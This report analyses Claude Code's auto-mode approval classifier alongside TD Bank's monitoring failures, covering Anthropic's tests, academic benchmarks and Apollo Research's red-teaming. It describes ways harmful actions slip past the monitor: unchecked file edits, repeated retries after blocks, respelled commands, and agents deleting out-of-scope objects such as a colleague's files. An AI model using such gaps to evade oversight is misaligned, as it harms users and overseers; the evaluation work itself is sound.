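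The limit on growth may matter more to the bank than the fines. Under the main OCC *Consent Order* (2024), TD's two US banks may not grow beyond their total assets of September 30, 2024 until they have complied. If they miss the deadline, the OCC can make them shrink by up to 7% a year. They also need the OCC's permission for new products until it accepts their procedures for assessing the risks, and after that for any new product with a medium or high risk of money laundering. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule by withholding each new tool from an agent until the monitor is set up to receive the actions the agent takes with it. The order treats testing thresholds and finding transactions outside automated monitoring as separate duties. It refers the bank to the 2011 model risk guidance, which the agencies have since replaced.

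TD nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024. In 2025, TD told investors that it expected to spend about $500 million that financial year on fixing its US anti-money-laundering controls. It expected to complete most of management's own actions by the end of the financial year, with further work and validation in 2026 and 2027. An independent compliance monitor, a firm of outside reviewers, serves for three years under the plea agreement and four under FinCEN's order, and sends progress reports to the authorities.

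Spending and completed tasks are weak evidence that the new system works. The review of past transactions that FinCEN ordered is a better test. In it, an outside consultant looks for suspicious activity since 2018 that the bank failed to report, including in ACH payments, Zelle and check deposits made by phone. The consultant's report, due by April 2027, should give the first serious estimate of how much the software missed because it never received the transactions.

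## Claude Code's approval classifier and its developer's tests

In auto mode, a classifier decides whether Claude Code may run a command. Previously, the user decided by answering a prompt. Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It became the default on several plans in August. Recent versions of Claude Code also start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on other plans, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

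Anthropic published test results for the classifier in March and August. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but gave no new error rates, so the August figures appear to be its latest.

### Which actions reach the classifier

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files or searching text, and any commands the user has chosen to allow. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because a programmer can review them through version control. The classifier checks the remaining actions, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project.

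These exclusions, unlike TD Bank's, have a stated reason. It is weaker for project files that version control doesn't track, because nobody can restore an earlier copy of them.

Users' own rules could open a bigger gap. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules but keeps narrow ones, so a rule for one script can still allow a destructive option that the rule's author never considered. Customers can close most of this gap with a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, though each command then waits for a verdict (Anthropic's configuration guide). Neither set of test results includes the share of harmful actions that bypass the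 classifier in ordinary use.

### What the classifier reads

The March version of the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its instructions included more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it to outside systems, disabling security logs and skipping reviews on shared systems. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the user is working in, but customers can add their own servers and services.

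The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and the action runs if the model doesn't flag it. If the model flags the action, it receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Few actions reach this slower second stage.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and it removes the output of the agent's tools because an attacker might have planted instructions there. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching real harmful actions when it also saw the explanations and outputs. It missed the fewest when it saw only the commands, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

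Because the tool output is hidden from the classifier, it can't determine whether an agent that deletes "job abc123" looked the job up or invented the ID. It may also be unable to determine what an existing script will do, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Shall We Approve?* that harm hidden this way often gets past approvers that judge only text. By August, Anthropic had given the classifier a few facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

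When one agent delegates part of a task to another, its instruction appears in the second agent's record where the user's message would normally be, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instruction at the handover and can refuse it. It reviews the second agent's actions again when the results come back, but then it only adds a warning.

### What happens after a block

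When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer approach without working around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present. It also blocks an action when the classifier fails to return a usable verdict, so such a fault delays the agent but doesn't let an unchecked command run.

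Because the agent can continue after a block, a mistaken block usually means only one retry, but a misbehaving agent also gets more chances to have a harmful action approved. If the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and its verdicts are independent, an agent that keeps trying has a 43% chance of getting one through before the third block. The real chance is probably lower, because the classifier reads the same user messages each time and should often reach the same verdict. A validator could measure it by letting a test agent retry after each block and counting harmful outcomes per task.

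### The March tests

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was a sample of its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second contained real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third contained generated attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| Test set | Actions | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
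|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary actions | 10,000 | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut the mistaken blocks from 850 to 40, but it also allowed harmful actions that the first stage had caught. These made up about 60% of the final misses among the overeager actions and about two-thirds of those among the data leaks.

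The second stage is still worth having at any plausible base rate. In the earlier example of one million actions, of which 100 are harmful, the first stage alone would stop about 93 of the 100 and wrongly block about 85,000 others. Both stages together would stop 83 and wrongly block about 4,000. Removing the second stage would add nearly 8,000 mistaken blocks for each extra harmful action stopped.

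The 17% figure is much less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to about nine misses out of 52, for which the exact 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%. (No whole number of misses gives 6.6% of 52, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs.)

Apart from sample size, two problems suggest that the true miss rate is more likely to be above 17% than below it. First, Anthropic used the 52 actions to tune the first stage and compared designs on its overeagerness test set, so they are not a held-out test set, and the classifier may do worse on new cases. Second, the actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to catch.

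The false-block rate may be higher for some customers. A company whose agents constantly use internal servers will get many more mistaken blocks until it lists those servers as trusted. The rate also depends on which actions Anthropic counted. If the 10,000 included file reads and other actions that skip the classifier, the classifier blocked more than 0.4% of the acceptable commands it judged.

The share of sessions that include a block doesn't show whether the blocks were correct. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block at Gusto, a software company that uses the classifier, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, sessions of only 26 actions would produce the same share even if every block were a mistake. Gusto would need to label a sample of the blocks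 to find out how many were correct.

### Misjudged consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The request was related to the force-push but didn't authorise it. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

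This may also be why the second stage adds misses. A model with time to reason can search the conversation for signs of consent, and in a long conversation it will often find something that looks like one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

The company has since made the rules about consent more explicit. Under its current configuration guide, most block rules are "soft", so a user can override them by specifically describing the action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. "Hard" rules apply whatever the user says, and by default they cover sending data to outsiders. With a hard rule, the classifier doesn't have to judge consent, which is the main cause of misses, but it also blocks users who do want the action. They have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves,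 which would quickly become irritating if a hard rule covered every deletion.

Customers can rewrite both lists. A customer who forgets to include the marker for the defaults in a new list of hard rules discards the built-in rule against data leaks. Anthropic's error rates may not hold for a classifier changed in this way. A command prints the rules in force, and a customer's validator should keep that output with each set of test results.

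### The test with 1,053 people

A miss rate of 17% means little unless we know what users would have caught themselves. Anthropic reported that users were approving 97% of permission prompts by August, up from the 93% it gave in March. It suggested that many users were approving prompts without reading them, and pointed out that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The approval rate is poor evidence for this, because if only one command in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of commands. Users also have many reasons besides safety to reject a plan.

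A controlled experiment provided better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, which gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then tested the classifier on the same commands.

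The published totals are enough to reconstruct the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%, a difference too large to be due to chance. The testers would also have added little as a second check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have reduced the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

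The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random. If it didn't, the rate may have dropped because people who click quickly reached more prompts.

The planted commands probably made the test easier for the classifier. They were clearly dangerous, and they replaced an unrelated prompt, so the user's messages were unlikely to contain anything the classifier could mistake for consent, which is its usual error. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If the sessions shared 20 commands, the 89% would depend mostly on how the classifier handled those 20, and the total of 1,053 sessions would make the figure look more precise than it is.

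A more serious objection is that the testers had nothing of their own at stake. They were working on someone else's code in an environment built for the study, and approving everything was a sensible way to finish their task. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully.

Some evidence counts against this objection. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Higher stakes did not seem to make developers more careful, since the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than the others did for six of the seven types of action. Among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% reported approving this way, compared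 with 43% of the others. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the survey can't provide a miss rate, but it gives little reason to expect that most people review actions carefully on real projects.

Anthropic also reported no false-block rate for the testers, or for the classifier on the testers' ordinary prompts. The classifier's false-block rate was 0.4% in March, so it is unlikely to have achieved 89% by blocking nearly everything, but a fair test would measure both misses and false blocks on the same sessions.

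### The study of flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A language model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a production database, which holds the live data a business depends on.

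Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity which the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

These were real projects with real consequences, which the experiment lacked. But users chose their own mode, and auto mode was not yet the default. A Gusto engineer quoted by Vorwerck leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, even if the people approving the actions are more careful. Users may also prefer auto mode for long tasks, which would bias the comparison in the other direction because a longer session has more chances to go wrong.

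"Manual" is also a loose description. Auto mode ignores a user's broadest permission rules, but manual mode applies them, so some commands in the manual group may have run without anyone seeing a prompt. The result may partly show that a classifier is safer than a permissive rule.

Because the study covered only flagged sessions, the harmful share also depends on how many harmless sessions were flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 100 contained serious unrequested harm that the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged about 1,600 manual sessions and 4,200 auto mode sessions overall, the harmful shares would be roughly 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally risky. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions in each group, so outsiders can't rule out this possibility or calculate an uncertainty interval.

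The labels may also undercount serious harm in auto mode. The grading model had to decide whether a user had explicitly asked for an action, which is the judgement that the classifier most often gets wrong. If the two models make similar mistakes, the grader will sometimes record a harmful action that the classifier missed as one the user requested, and leave it out of auto mode's total. Human reviewers could check a sample of sessions without knowing which mode the user had chosen. Until somebody does that, the study provides modest support for the claim that auto mode is no worse than manual approval as people currently use it, and weak support for the claim that it more than halves serious harm.

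### Which reviewer to compare it with

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a large improvement for users who had switched off all permission checks and "arguably a regression" for those who carefully reviewed every action. The August tests compared auto mode with typical users. All three comparisons are reasonable, but they are relevant to different people.

According to the August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, so running without any checks is a realistic alternative to using the classifier. For users who bypass the checks, any classifier that stops some harmful actions and rarely interrupts their work is an improvement, unless it encourages them to take bigger risks.

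The inattentive approver is the right comparison for choosing a default, since a default mostly affects people who don't change it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust in the agent. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were close to this kind of reviewer. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still stop only 41% of them.

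Nobody has properly measured how well a careful human approver performs. The closest figures come from a browser game in which players approve or reject an agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses more than 40,000 plays. Players had good reason to pay attention, because they knew threats were coming and about 34% of the commands were threats.

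| Reviewer | What they reviewed | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | Any action | 0% |
| Paid testers after 50 or more prompts | One planted command per session | about 5% |
| All paid testers | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Game players | Frequent threats, under time pressure | about 66% |
| Auto mode in March | 52 real overeager actions | 83% |
| Auto mode in August | The testers' planted commands | 89% |

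The tests used different commands, so the table can't be used to rank the classifier against the players, but it does show how much human performance may depend on the setting. Of the players, 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. However, each play contained only three or four threats on average, so someone who misses a third of threats would still catch all of them about a quarter of the time. Blocking a fifth of safe commands would also be intolerable at work.

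Even a careful reviewer is also limited by what the approval prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, found 31 in which the prompt didn't tell the user enough. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The classifier has a similar limitation, but a person can open the file before answering.

Careful reviewers would also be hard to identify in advance. Among the developers in the survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest (Wu, Wermke and colleagues). The difference could easily be chance. A company therefore can't assume that its most conscientious programmers are good at approving commands, and should test these programmers with planted commands before deciding that they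 don't need a classifier.

The number of harmful actions that get through also depends on how many Claude attempts. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, and agents that run overnight attempt things that nobody would have supervised before. The testers missed nearly eight times as many of the planted commands as the classifier did, so auto mode could expose users to several times more harmful attempts and still let fewer through than the testers would. But a classifier that missed 17% of real overeager actions would let through 70% more than a careful person who missed 10%, even at the same volume.

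A randomized trial could settle most of this. Anthropic could delay the new default for a randomly chosen group of accounts, then compare serious harm across all sessions in both groups, including those where users switched modes. That would remove the effect of users' choices without relying on planted commands. The trial would have to be large because serious harm is rare, but a change of default already affects a large number of sessions.

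Anthropic lets users require a prompt for particular commands while the classifier handles the rest, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. A person who sees three prompts a day will probably read them more carefully than one who sees a hundred. However, these rules match the text of a command, so a rule for "git push" doesn't match the same operation written as "git -C <folder> push". Users can test a rule against alternative spellings before relying on it.

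## What independent researchers found when they tested approval classifiers

Anthropic chose the cases and set the labels in its own tests of Claude Code's classifier. Two groups of academic researchers have since tested the classifier on harder requests, where the user clearly wants something done but doesn't say exactly what the agent may touch. In April, Ji, Li and colleagues found that Claude Code's auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions in their test (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested a newer version of Claude Code and two rival products, and found that most of the misses occurred because nobody had given the classifiers the relevant rules (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

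### The AmPermBench test

AmPermBench, a benchmark built by Ji and colleagues, has 128 requests for routine maintenance. In each, a user asks the agent to cancel stale computing jobs, restart unhealthy services, delete old code branches or delete stale stored files (artifacts). Each of these four tasks comes in 32 versions, which vary in how plainly the user asks, how precisely the user names the target, and whether the target is in a low-impact or high-impact area. The requests range from naming a single job to cancel to remarking that the stale jobs for a whole range of tickets "could use some attention".

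Under a fixed rule, the agent may change only objects that match the ticket numbers in the request, belong to the user and are in the right area. Each test environment also contains similar objects that don't meet all three conditions, such as a colleague's job for the same ticket. Ji and colleagues ran each request once, with simulated command-line tools and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. They then compared auto mode's decision on each of 253 state-changing actions with the rule.

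| Actions | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Acceptable, blocked | Acceptable, allowed | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 that the classifier judged | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits that bypassed it | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate runs from 74% to 87%. The middle row is more worrying than its miss rate suggests, because the classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it judged and 32% of the acceptable ones. Blocking three in ten actions at random would have done about as well on this workload.

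The classifier's verdicts on nearly identical commands also varied. In eight of the requests, the agent tried to delete four branches from the shared server, three belonging to the user, Alex, and one to a colleague, Alice. The classifier blocked two of these requests and allowed six. After one of the blocks, the agent tried again without Alice's branch, which is what a block should lead to.

Auto mode made little difference. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 with no permission checks. The whole gain came from service restarts, where the classifier also most often blocked work the user had authorised.

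### File edits that never reached the classifier

Claude Code's classifier doesn't check edits to project files, and in AmPermBench some of those files recorded the state of the simulated systems. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an artifact, it often removed the artifact's entry from the file that listed artifacts. Such edits made up 36.8% of all actions. They went unchecked, like the transfers that TD Bank left out of its monitoring, so a better classifier would not have caught them.

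Of the 142 unsafe actions, 91 (64%) reached the classifier, which blocked 30% of those, so auto mode stopped 19% overall. Even if the classifier had also checked the edits and caught them at the same rate as the commands, the overall miss rate would only have fallen from 81% to 70%.

The gap is probably smaller in most real projects. The benchmark left the expected commands off the agent's search path, which pushed it towards editing files, and cancelling a job on a real cluster usually takes more than editing a list. But some companies keep live systems' settings in project files, and software updates the systems to match. A validator can check for this gap by trying to cause the same harm through every tool the agent has, such as a storage command, a short script and a direct edit. A test set organised by type of command would not reveal that one of these methods works.

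### How far to trust the labels

Claude Opus labelled the 253 actions by comparing each with the rule. A person then independently labelled 50 of them and agreed with Claude on 44. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.82. Reversing all six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%.

The published log of actions shows a larger inconsistency in how the judge labelled direct edits to state files and audit logs. Of the 78 misses in artifact cleanup, 24 affected only artifacts that the user had authorised the agent to delete. The judge labelled them unsafe because the agent had edited a state file or an audit log instead of using the storage command. In job cancellation, the judge accepted the same kind of edit as safe, including about 14 edits to jobs outside the authorised set. Some of those jobs belonged to another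 user.

Judging both tasks by their targets alone would remove the 24 misses and add about 14. These errors nearly cancel out, so the overall miss rate would stay at roughly 80%, but one of the more detailed findings does not hold up. Ji and colleagues report a miss rate of 94% when the user named a single object and 78% for the widest requests, and suggest that the classifier looks for bulk operations instead of checking whether each target is authorised. They warn that the mix of tasks explains part of the difference. The labels are a bigger problem, because 14 of the 17 misses on single named objects were counted because of the method used, not the target.

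### Why 81% doesn't contradict 17%

Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% on real overeager actions, and Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't refute it. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work in which an agent went too far, while AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden objects side by side under almost identical names. It is also better to compare Anthropic's 17% with the 70% figure, because the 17% covers only the classifier and leaves out file edits.

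Both rates could be right. If a share $s$ of the harmful actions that reach a classifier resemble the benchmark's and the rest resemble Anthropic's, the overall miss rate is

$$m = (1-s)\times 17\% + s \times 70\%$$

The miss rate would be 22% if one in ten harmful actions were of the kind in the benchmark, and 44% if half were. Nobody has published an estimate of $s$, which surely differs between a programmer working alone and a team that shares servers.

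### Three products, and rules nobody had stated

Yang and colleagues ran the AmPermBench requests on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They used an executable answer key to label each action by its targets, which avoids the problem with methods. They counted only actions that reached a classifier. The table shows the share of each kind of action that the classifiers blocked, with the April result for comparison.

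| Classifier | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, April | 27 of 91 (30%) | 22 of 69 (32%) | 70% |
| Claude Code, November | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 54% |
| Codex, November | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 93% |
| Qwen Code, November | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 80% |

None of the three products blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. The miss rates can't be used to rank the classifiers, because each one judged its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's agent went out of scope much less often than Codex's. They also don't show that Claude Code improved after April. Its miss rate is based on only 24 actions, so the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 74%. The classifier missed 13 of those actions at first, then 10 and 16 when Yang and colleagues resubmitted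 them twice.

They then looked for the rule that each out-of-scope action had broken. For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. The answer key contained limits that the classifiers had never received, on owners, areas and components (parts of the software).

### One deletion judged twice

For example, suppose Alex asks the agent to delete the stale artifacts for ticket range 48xx in the development area, and five artifacts match.

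| Stale artifact | Owner | Component | Fits the request as written | Permitted by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints for tickets 4812, 4819 and 4827 | Alex | auth | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoint for ticket 4812 | Alex | billing | Yes | No |
| Checkpoint for ticket 4812 | Sam | auth | Yes | No |

In Yang and colleagues' example, the agent proposed deleting another user's artifact and the classifier approved, which counts as a miss. The researchers then added the missing ownership restriction to the request and resubmitted the same deletion, and the classifier blocked it. The action and its label were the same both times, but only the second request contained grounds for blocking it.

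The ground truth is even more clearly wrong about the billing checkpoint. Some versions of the request ask the agent to delete "my stale artifacts", and the checkpoint belongs to Alex, has the right ticket number and is in the right area. It meets every part of the rule that Ji and colleagues describe, yet their ground truth marks it as protected, so a classifier that approves its deletion has arguably done nothing wrong.

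The mistake with Sam's checkpoint is harder to excuse. Most people would expect an agent not to delete a colleague's files without permission, and the user's silence shouldn't count as permission. A classifier can't apply that rule if it doesn't know who owns the file, so Yang and colleagues tested whether more information would help. They had nine models judge the same recorded actions with and without the tools' output and each target's owner and status. The average miss rate was 58% without this information and 59% with it, so missing facts were not the main problem. The models evidently don't treat other people's property as off limits by default.

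An operator has to decide what its approval classifier should do when the user hasn't said whether an action is allowed, and label the test cases to match before anyone counts misses. Blocking every such action would be safer but would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. Asking the user may be best for deletions, if the questions are rare enough that people keep reading them.

### Stating the rules

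To measure how much the missing rules mattered, Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request stating the permitted area, owner and component, then resubmitted the recorded actions. For branches, the sentence named the protected branches instead of a component.

| Classifier | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, rules stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, rules stated |
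|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The paper's summary gives the fall in misses for the 132 actions, but its detailed results cover all 143. Both error rates fell, and a lower threshold could not have caused that. The classifiers could therefore separate the two groups once they were given the boundary between them.

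*SudoBench* (2026) found something similar when it tested agents instead of classifiers. Its tasks come in pairs, one authorised and one forbidden, which look identical unless the agent receives information about permissions. Without that information, models carried out both tasks in 55% of pairs and neither in 34%. Stating what each party may do raised scores on one family of tasks from 5% to 52%.

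The approval classifiers probably improved about as much as stated rules could make them. Yang and colleagues wrote the added rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct, and eight sentences covered every task. A real user would have to anticipate which neighbouring objects the agent might confuse with the right ones. Nobody has tested how the classifiers cope with a rule that is incomplete or out of date.

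Some of the remaining misses occurred because the classifier wasn't given the tools' output. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identifier, which doesn't show whose job it is. With the rules stated, the nine models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without that output and 4% with it. But including the output would expose the classifier to planted instructions, a risk that Yang and colleagues didn't test. Trusted software could instead look up the job's owner and give the classifier only that fact.

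Codex's classifier has a different fault, which is that it sometimes approves actions it has rated as poorly authorised. It rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the rules stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated as high risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated as medium risk, usually on the grounds that the action was small or reversible. OpenAI could fix this without a better model by changing how the two ratings combine.

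Stating the rules helped the agents even more than it helped the classifiers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. A team with limited time might therefore gain more from writing down who owns what than from adjusting its gate, though it would still need the gate for situations its rules don't cover.

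### A lower miss rate produced by refusals

Yang and colleagues also tried stronger models as classifiers. For Codex and Qwen Code, a stronger model from the same company missed slightly more. For Claude Code, replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5.5 cut the misses from 10 of 24 to 1.

Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the classifier's second stage. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block, so it blocked every action that the first stage hadn't approved, whether or not the user had authorised it.

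On 224 authorised actions from a separate set of tasks involving planted instructions, switching to the stronger model increased wrongful blocks from 23 to 134, raising the false-block rate from 10% to 60%. Anyone who had looked only at the miss rate would have chosen that model and made the product nearly unusable.

Blocking is still the right response to a missing verdict, but a validator should count these blocks separately from those that follow a judgement. The refusals may also be easy to fix. Yang and colleagues recorded them with the second stage's original format, and in their wider comparison of models they added a version for Opus 5.5 with one field renamed. Testing the exact prompt and model together would catch this kind of fault before release.

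### What a miss rate describes

By November 2026, researchers had published miss rates for Claude Code's classifier that ranged from 8% to 70%.

| Test | Workload | What made an action wrong | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real overeager actions | An employee refused or reported it | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | AmPermBench | A fixed rule, plus some objections to method | 70% |
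| Anthropic, August | 1,053 planted commands | It was clearly dangerous | 11% |
| Yang and colleagues, November | AmPermBench | An answer key that the request left mostly unstated | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues, November | The same recorded actions, resubmitted | The same answer key, with its rules stated | 8% |

The classifier version also changed between some of these tests, but not between the last two. A miss rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of monitor, workload and definition of authority, and a buyer can learn very little from it without knowing all three. Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a miss rate also describe how they labelled the actions, what the requests specified about scope and what information the classifier had access to.

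Validators could also have reviewers label each test case twice, first seeing only what the monitor saw, then seeing the full facts and the operator's complete rules. If reviewers judge an allowed action wrong on the first reading, the monitor made a bad judgement. If they judge it wrong only on the second, the operator needs to give the monitor more information or write down a rule. Both kinds of miss do harm and should count towards the gate's total, but retraining the monitor would fix only the first.

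### The case against reading these as field rates

Neither study estimates how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. All 128 requests come from four templates, so the evidence is narrower than 253 actions might suggest. Artifact cleanup alone accounted for 78 of the 115 misses in the April study. Three of the four templates tell the agent not to ask a follow-up question if it has enough information to act, which removes the most sensible response to a vague request. More than half of the actions in the April study were unsafe, compared with a tiny share of normal traffic.

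If auto mode blocked 32% of acceptable commands in normal work, as it did on the benchmark, a session with ten such commands would have a 98% chance of at least one block. At Gusto, only about 10% of sessions had one. The benchmark clearly contains far more difficult cases than normal work does, and its miss rate is likely inflated for the same reason.

The benchmark may also be too easy in one respect. All the out-of-scope actions in the November study came from agents trying to help, and neither study included an attacker who learns what the classifier allows.

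The underlying problem also occurs in real use, and Anthropic's incident log includes a vague request to clean up branches. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, based 69 kinds of task on documented incidents, known vulnerabilities and the behaviour of real tools, then compared the state of each system before and after the agent ran. With confirmation prompts switched off, agents changed the wrong object or did more than necessary in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. These requests were also deliberately vague, but the results suggest that a gate will face many out-of-scope actions wherever users write this way.

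An operator can find out how much this matters by sampling its users' requests and counting how many leave the target or the owner unclear. If almost none do, the benchmark's miss rate is mostly irrelevant to that operator. If a fifth of the requests that lead to deletions are unclear, the operator should report a separate miss rate for them, because an average over all traffic would hide how often the classifier misses them.

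## Testers hired or hosted by the developer

Testers who work with a monitor's developer can report faults before a launch and then check the repairs. This gives them a better chance of getting faults fixed than academic researchers, who can publish a monitor's miss rate but can't make the developer act on it. In return, the developer controls what the testers it works with can see and often has a say in what they publish. Whether these testers provide effective challenge, meaning criticism that gets a model changed, depends on these terms as well as on their skill.

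### Apollo Research's attacks on auto mode

Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks trying to get harmful actions past the classifier. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes three methods. Testers inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions, ran the classifier on existing benchmarks, and generated attacks during a session instead of waiting for the agent to misbehave.

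For its own datasets, Apollo Research inserts failures from a library of more than 40 kinds, some of which have happened in real use. If an inserted action looks out of place in the session, the monitor may catch it for that reason, and the measured miss rate would then be too low.

Testers also have to decide when a monitor should have acted. Apollo Research asks whether a blocking monitor should step in when an agent introduces a risky change, or only when the agent runs or publishes it. If a monitor lets an agent write a harmful script but blocks the command that runs it, that counts as a miss when the test scores each step but not when it scores the outcome.

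Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with recommendations. Anthropic hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings and clearer rules on handling data. Apollo then tested it again on a held-out set of attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that, on this set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

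The retest would have been weak evidence without the held-out set. If many of the shared attacks had sent data to the same website, Anthropic could have stopped them all by naming that website in the classifier's instructions. The miss rate on the shared set would have dropped sharply, but the change probably wouldn't have stopped unseen attacks, which could use a different site. The "about half" figure is therefore better evidence than the fall from 12% to 7%, which includes attacks that Anthropic could tune against. Anthropic didn't publish a miss rate for the held-out set alone.

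The two percentages also apply to groups of very different sizes. If the old version missed 12% of 1,000 attacks, it missed 120 and caught 880. Catching half of the misses gains 60 attacks, and losing 2% of the catches removes about 18, so the new miss rate is 7.8%, close to the published figure. If the old version had missed only 3% of attacks, the same two rates would have raised its miss rate to 3.4%. Developers therefore have more need to check which attacks a repair causes a monitor to miss when the monitor already catches most of them.

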